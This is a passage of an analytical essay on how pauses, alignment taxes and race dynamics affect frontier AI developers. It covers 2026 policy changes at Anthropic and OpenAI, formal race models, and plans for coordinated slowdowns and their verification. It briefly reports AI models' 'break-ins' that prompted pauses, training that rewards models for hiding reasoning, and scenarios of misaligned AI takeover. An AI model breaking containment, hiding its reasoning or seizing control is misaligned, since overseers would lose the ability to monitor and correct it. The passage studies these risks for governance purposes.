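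Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier commitment was less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

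Like the safe-lead view, the new rule treats a lead as time that a careful developer can spend on safety. But Yudkowsky wanted a project to secure its lead before building anything dangerous, while Anthropic's rule lets the company continue without a lead. Suppose a model needs four months of safety work. With an eight-month lead, Anthropic could do the work and still be first. With a one-month lead, the model would need just as much work but Anthropic would no longer be committed to pausing, so the rule offers the least protection when competition is closest.

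The policy replaces the old commitment with more disclosure. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and has promised a report on risks every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company calls the goals ambitious but says they are not hard commitments.

Both companies stopped some work in August, so competition hasn't made pauses impossible. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took OpenAI's pause as a good sign. She argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than aim for a delay of a fixed length. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her remarks, cautioned that developers weren't guaranteed to do this and that market pressure would affect how long such efforts lasted.

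The two pauses came at about the same time, which helped preserve the developers' relative positions. If one developer is six weeks ahead and stops for two, its lead falls to four weeks, but if its rival also stops for two weeks, the lead stays at six. Both still lose two weeks of sales and research.

Anthropic wants companies and governments to agree on such pauses. In August it distinguished between pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, and pacing across the field, which requires governments and companies to cooperate. It called for a lawful and verifiable way to pace the field as soon as possible. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI's *Sam Altman,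 Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it.

Outside evaluators take up little calendar time, so a company can accept them without falling far behind. The other two steps would allow longer delays, but no company can carry them out alone.

### Weeks beside years

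The announced delays look very short compared with Yudkowsky's claim that a careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. OpenAI's two general training pauses came to 25 days, about 3% of two years. Even if all three delays held up the same model one after another, which is unlikely, adding the longest estimate for GPT-6.1 Astra brings the total to roughly ten weeks.

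The percentage of time that a delay adds depends on when one starts counting. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in the middle of October, users would have waited only about six weeks for a better model, so its cancellation nearly doubled the wait. The same delay of about five weeks would add only about 2% to a four-year project.

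The public record is also incomplete. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback and April freeze only at the end of August, while explaining its models' break-ins. Without the break-ins, outsiders might never have heard of the rollback or the freeze. Other developers may have lost weeks to similar problems and said nothing, and a company that planned extra months for safety from the start wouldn't need to announce a pause.

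These companies resumed work when they had met their own requirements, so the dates show how long they were prepared to wait. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was estimating how long it would take to align an AI powerful enough to decide the world's future. OpenAI needed eleven days to secure its research systems in September, but in November it still didn't trust the alignment of its models enough to train them with live internet access.

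## Which cost decides a competition

Whether a ten-week delay matters depends on what developers are competing for. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo imagined three futures in which different costs would decide the outcome.

In the scenario he calls FOOM, an AI system at one laboratory starts to improve very fast while its costs fall, and whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. Control over the future then depends mostly on which project finishes first. A project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build than its rival's, even if that system would be twice as capable at half the price.

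In a gradual economic takeover, growth speeds up over several decades and billions of AGI agents come to dominate the economy. No person, group or AI holds most of the power, so the most popular designs have the most influence over the future. Price and performance decide which designs become popular, and when a design first becomes available is mostly irrelevant.

The third scenario is a final conflict, in which several powerful factions fight for almost a decade through propaganda, alliances and other means short of open war. A poorer faction can win with a better strategy, so each faction wants the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares much less about their price.

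Kokotajlo used these futures to show that an alignment method could suit one competition and fail in another, without claiming that they were the most likely. He guessed that iterated amplification would be ready fairly early but expensive and somewhat weak. In FOOM that might be good enough, since the leading project could probably raise the extra money, perhaps by being nationalised. Training the best existing AI to learn human values would probably take longer to get right but reduce performance little afterwards, which suits a gradual takeover.

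However, a slower competition isn't always safer. An unaligned system can save money by sacrificing things people value, and even small savings add up over a long competition. But a very fast competition leaves no time for alignment. Kokotajlo suggested that people should perhaps hope for a speed in between.

Leike similarly distinguished AI sold in a market from AI that does alignment research. His warning about a 10% performance tax applied to the market, where customers who use a model through an API (a connection from their own software) can easily switch suppliers. He noted that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards than DALL·E 2 and became more widely used, though he cautioned that the products also differed in other ways.

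AI that does alignment research doesn't have to win customers, and Leike thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for it. If the research would permanently solve alignment, the acceptable tax would depend on how much money people could raise in time. For example, if the research would cost $5 billion without the tax and people could raise $200 billion, they could afford a tenfold tax ($50 billion in total) but not a hundredfold one ($500 billion).

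Delay would still matter, and a performance tax can cause delay if the extra compute has to run in sequence. A system that has to reason for ten times as many steps will take about ten times as long, whereas ten copies can write ten answers at the same time.

### Converting a compute penalty into a delay

Comparing a tenfold slowdown with a two-year delay requires a common unit. One option is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and its aligned system needs p times as much as an unaligned system of the same capability. After d years the developer has g^d times as much as it started with. It makes up for the penalty when g^d = p, so the delay in years is

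d = ln p / ln g

The result depends heavily on g. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make it three to six times as effective each year, g is between 15 and 30. These rates are assumptions, so a much lower value is also worth testing. Christiano's estimate that the cost of a given AI system halves in about a year implies that g is 2 for a developer whose spending stays the same. The delays below are calculated for g values of 2, 15 and 30.

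| Compute penalty | Delay if g = 2 | Delay if g = 15 | Delay if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3 months | 25 days | 20 days |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 10 months | 8 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 20 months | 16 months |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 31 months | 24 months |

A two-year delay is equivalent to a penalty of g², which is 4 times at the slowest rate, 225 times at the middle rate and 900 times at the fastest.

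This helps compare the costs that worried Christiano and Yudkowsky. A tenfold slowdown is worse than a two-year delay only if effective compute grows by less than about 3.2 times a year (the square root of 10). If the penalties measured on small models also applied to leading ones, then at the two faster growth rates, giving up looped transformers would put a developer one to four weeks behind, while using weight-sparse networks would put it 16 to 31 months behind.

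The formula can also include a lead. Let L be the developer's lead and D the delay from serial work, both in years. The careful developer stays ahead if

D + ln p / ln g < L

With a one-year lead, g = 15 and no serial work, a developer could accept a penalty of up to 15 times without falling behind. Six months of serial work would halve the lead and reduce the maximum penalty to just under four times. Time costs and performance costs therefore use up the same lead, and a developer that could stay ahead under either one may fall behind under both.

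The two costs aren't fully interchangeable, though. A developer can often overcome a compute penalty by waiting, but even 225 times its rivals' compute wouldn't shorten two years of experiments that have to be run one after another.

The formula also assumes that the permitted design keeps improving with more compute. If its performance levels off below the target, it will never reach the target, however long the delay. If it improves more slowly than the banned design, the penalty grows. For example, suppose the penalty starts at 10 times and doubles every year while g is 15. After three years the penalty is 80 times, and the delay has risen from 10 months to 19.

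The developer pays for extra inference compute with every answer. By the formula, the 23.7% increase from Anthropic's first classifiers is equivalent to a delay of three or four weeks at the faster rates. But customers compare products on the same day, and waiting a month doesn't remove the difference if the rival's costs have fallen too. If the developer loses customers as a result, it will have less money for compute, and its own g will fall.

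### Safety subtracted from capability

These calculations show what a developer could afford, but a developer might choose to take fewer precautions than that. Researchers have modelled this choice by assuming that each competitor does what is best for itself given what the others do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is

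c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it did, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when

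s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety, if this formula gives a number above 1. Each team therefore takes fewer precautions when there are more rivals, when the teams dislike each other more, or when µ is small and cutting corners makes more difference to who wins.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. At that level, the second team gains nothing by taking enough risk to overtake the leader. This supports part of the safe-lead view, since the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead without losing.

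The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and knows a rival is close. Adding teams usually increases the risk of disaster, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If µ is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to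 beat one.

The score combines time and performance costs, because precautions lower the number that determines who finishes first. In the model, a safe system that arrives late is therefore the same as one that is less capable. The model also leaves out costs that continue after the race and the difficulty of safety research. Any team can make its system completely safe by giving up one point, whereas Yudkowsky doubted that developers would know how to do this, however much they were willing to give up.

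Design restrictions appear only indirectly in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. They suggested steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, which would raise µ, but a team in the model can't choose between two designs.

### Compute divided between safety and performance

A later model comes closer to a pure performance cost. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assumed that each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If X_P and X_S are the two amounts, the developer gets

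performance P = B × X_P^β

safety S = A × X_S^α × P^(−θ)

Here A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The size of the alignment tax depends on θ. If θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. If θ is zero, added capability doesn't make safety harder to achieve, and if θ is negative, it makes safety easier. The team thought θ might be zero or negative where only safe products sell well, as with self-driving cars.

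S is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so S = 4 means an 80% chance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so a slightly weaker system can still win.

The two equations can also express Christiano's test of whether alignment takes a falling share of the budget. To keep S constant, a developer has to increase its safety compute in proportion to

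X_P^(θβ/α)

If θ is less than α/β, the exponent is below 1 and the share spent on safety falls as the system grows. If θ is greater than α/β, the share rises.

Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold determines how the price of compute affects safety. When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β and more likely if θ is less. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, S is 4, and each developer quadruples the compute it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to 85%. If θ is 2, the chance falls to 67%. A policy that makes compute scarce could therefore make a disaster more likely if the low-tax thesis is right and less likely if it is wrong.

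The model also gives some support for giving one developer a large lead. A big enough subsidy can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because rivals can no longer compete with the subsidized developer, which can then spend its cheap compute on safety. But a small subsidy can increase the risk. The result for large subsidies also depends on the assumption that developers want only to win. A developer that valued a more capable system for its own sake might keep spending on performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

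Helping the more careful developer isn't always best either. When the developers disagreed about how bad a disaster would be, subsidizing the more worried one sometimes led its rival to cut corners more than the worried developer could offset. These findings come from solving the equations at many chosen values, so they are weaker than mathematical proofs.

Everyone in this model acts once and at the same time, so the model represents a performance cost and the compute part of the development cost, but not a delay. It also leaves out restrictions on what a system may do. The team treats these as a separate kind of choice, and gives the example of a self-driving mode that is safer because the developer has limited it to motorways.

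In the model, all developers know one another's abilities, so it doesn't test Armstrong's finding about information. But Jensen's team cites work by Emery-Xu and others in which making capabilities public usually reduced the risk, except in an intense race where cutting corners almost guaranteed victory. Armstrong's result is therefore not a good general argument for secrecy.

### A tax that rises and falls

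The investment needed for safety may also change as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) plots the safety investment a technology needs against the investment in its capabilities. Some problems have a solution that takes little further investment once found, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work because the technology keeps creating new weaknesses. Many are a mixture.

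He expects the required tax to start low, because a weak technology can't do much harm, and then rise to a peak while safety research is unfinished. Once people have discovered everything useful about the technology, the tax should settle at a constant level. For AI, he thinks the peak probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

An invented example shows why the peak matters:

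| Total spent on capability | Safety spending needed | Required tax | Safety spending at a steady 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 50% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% | $10 billion |

A developer that always spends 10% on safety is safe at the start and at the end, but it is $4 billion short in the middle. If it stops capability work at that point and can spend $10 billion a year on safety, it needs almost five months to catch up. That assumes money is the only limit. Cotton-Barratt thinks a sudden peak could be harder to manage than a gradual one, especially if capabilities come in large jumps, because almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while.

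The peak of the alignment tax and its long-run level matter in different competitions. In Kokotajlo's FOOM scenario, a developer has to get past the peak before its rivals do, and a small permanent tax would have little effect on the result. In a gradual economic takeover, developers may have time to get past the peak, but a permanent tax gives unaligned competitors an advantage that lasts for decades.

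Cotton-Barratt measures everything in a common resource, such as dollars or months of researchers' time, so his curve mainly describes development and running costs. He says that he left out serial time, among other things. Some safety work may be possible only after a certain capability exists, and some may need time for thought. The true tax at the peak could then be a delay that more spending would not remove. His basic graph also doesn't show what a developer gives up when it abandons one design for another.

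### Plans for different leads

Some recent plans start from how much time is available. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, published a scenario in July 2026 that recommends one plan and sketches several others. Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

| Plan | What would happen | Time for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| S | Governments shut down advanced AI development | No fixed limit |
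| A | The US and China agree to slow down | About ten years |
| B | The US fights China's AI effort, for example by sabotage, to gain time | As long as this keeps rivals back |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | Part of a lead of 1–12 months |
| D | Companies race to superintelligence | None set aside |

The ten-year delay comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the agreement moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The lead in Plan C comes from a draft roadmap that the summary *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) credits to "Ryan and Thomas", apparently the AI researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen.

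Plan C is the closest of these to MIRI's old idea of a safe lead, but the lead is shorter and the developer doesn't start with a design chosen for safety. Under this plan, a responsible company keeps improving its AI until it can take over both AI research and safety research. The company then pauses and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy, before putting it in charge of developing and aligning its successors.

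The roadmap recommends pausing late because more capable AI can do more safety work in each remaining month. The company must also keep part of its lead for afterwards, since the AI will need time to align its successors while rivals catch up. Even so, the roadmap describes a misaligned AI takeover as arguably the plan's most likely outcome.

By this formula, a company would have little room under Plan C. With a one-month lead, no serial delay and g between 15 and 30, it could absorb a compute penalty of only 25–33%. A 12-month lead would be enough for a tenfold penalty, but only if everything else took less than two to four months. Growth could be much faster once AI does most AI research, and a given delay would then set the company back even further.

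The time cost comes first in Plan C, because a company that runs out of time never gets an aligned system. The performance cost then affects whether competitors adopt the company's method. If the aligned system is nearly as good as an unaligned one, the company can give its method to competitors, who have little reason to refuse it. If the performance cost remains high, competitors who are racing hard won't use the method, and the company would have to stay ahead, persuade governments to require the method, or sabotage its rivals. Even the leader could fall behind, according to the roadmap, if it sacrificed too much for safety.

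A method with a low alignment tax also makes it less important for the careful company to win. The roadmap describes a strategy it calls "self immolation", in which the leader stops improving its AI, puts all its resources into safety and lets another company overtake it. The careful company then gives its results to the new leader. It no longer has to finish its safety work while it is ahead, but it still has to finish before another company builds dangerous AI. The strategy works only if the new leader adopts the method and uses it correctly. According to the roadmap, companies are very unlikely to choose this strategy because their chief executives will want to stay ahead.

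### How an agreement changes the costs

Under Plan A, developers don't have to finish alignment work in the time that one company is ahead of its competitors. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026) explains that joint regulation would let the US and China take the time they need without either fearing that the other was cutting corners and racing ahead. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development could then take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

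A slowdown reduces the disadvantage from delay much more than the disadvantage from lower performance. If an agreement cuts the growth of effective compute from a factor of 15 a year to a factor of 2, a developer that waits two years falls behind by a factor of 4 instead of 225. But a developer with a tenfold compute penalty needs more than three years, instead of ten months, to make up for it.

An agreement can also require everyone to accept the same performance cost or give up the same designs, but participants will be tempted to cheat for as long as the unaligned alternative is better. If a prohibited system needs only a tenth of the compute that a permitted one does, its owner gains every time it runs.

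An agreement also has costs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a longer halt. It accepts that this would give up the US lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, but still recommends it over a race. Mowshowitz reports that the AI Futures team rejected a complete shutdown because they expected such an agreement to be unstable. If they are right, countries should not ask for a delay so long that the agreement would collapse.

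### What rivals can check

An agreement also depends on what countries can verify. A halt in large training runs is probably the easiest promise to check, because it concerns physical objects. Plan A would put the supply of AI chips under joint control, record where chips are already concentrated and audit data centres. Inspectors could then look for unusual activity without deciding whether any model was aligned.

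Checking design restrictions requires more access. An inspector who knows how much compute a company uses can't tell from that whether the company is training a looped transformer or rewarding its models for hiding their reasoning. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) says that under Plan A, frontier training centres would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Outsiders could then check many restrictions on training, provided companies used the methods they published.

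Performance costs look hardest to verify. A company could show that it had spent 20% of its compute on safety without showing that the work was good. Under Plan A, data centres that serve customers would stay private, so a company might also skip expensive monitoring there without outsiders noticing. The roadmap suggests that AI inspectors could examine private information and report only whether a company had complied, but countries would have to trust those inspectors.

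This ordering follows from what each check would have to examine, and nobody has tested it on a real agreement of this kind. The nearest evidence about behaviour comes from *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which reports what facilitators saw in 43 sessions of a role-playing game whose players represented governments and AI companies. In these sessions, companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Deception was common even when players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety.

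The games also suggest that developers shouldn't count on a long lead. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, and players commonly stole one another's models or methods. But the designers wrote the rules, and the findings rely on the facilitators' experience, so the games are better evidence of how an agreement could fail than of how often it would.

Better algorithms could make even a halt hard to verify, because inspectors who can find a huge data centre might miss a small group of chips. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and research makes algorithms three times as efficient each year, the same system would need only about 400 chips after five years. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, it would need about 13.

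A commenter on *AI 2040* argued that this assumption is wrong because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on the scale of compute. If that share of progress, measured in orders of magnitude, stopped when compute stopped growing, the annual gain would fall from 3x to about 1.12x. The system would still need about 58,000 chips after five years, and hardware limits would work much better.

AI Futures Project doesn't rely on that. Its plan also tries to slow algorithmic progress, while letting countries build more data centres. Another commenter preferred to restrict compute heavily and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15–30 years in many cases. A third wanted governments to restrict the spread of new ideas as well. Someone else replied that if the US and Chinese governments both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm and kept it from everyone else, either could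 run it secretly, because governments can probably hide larger projects than private groups can.
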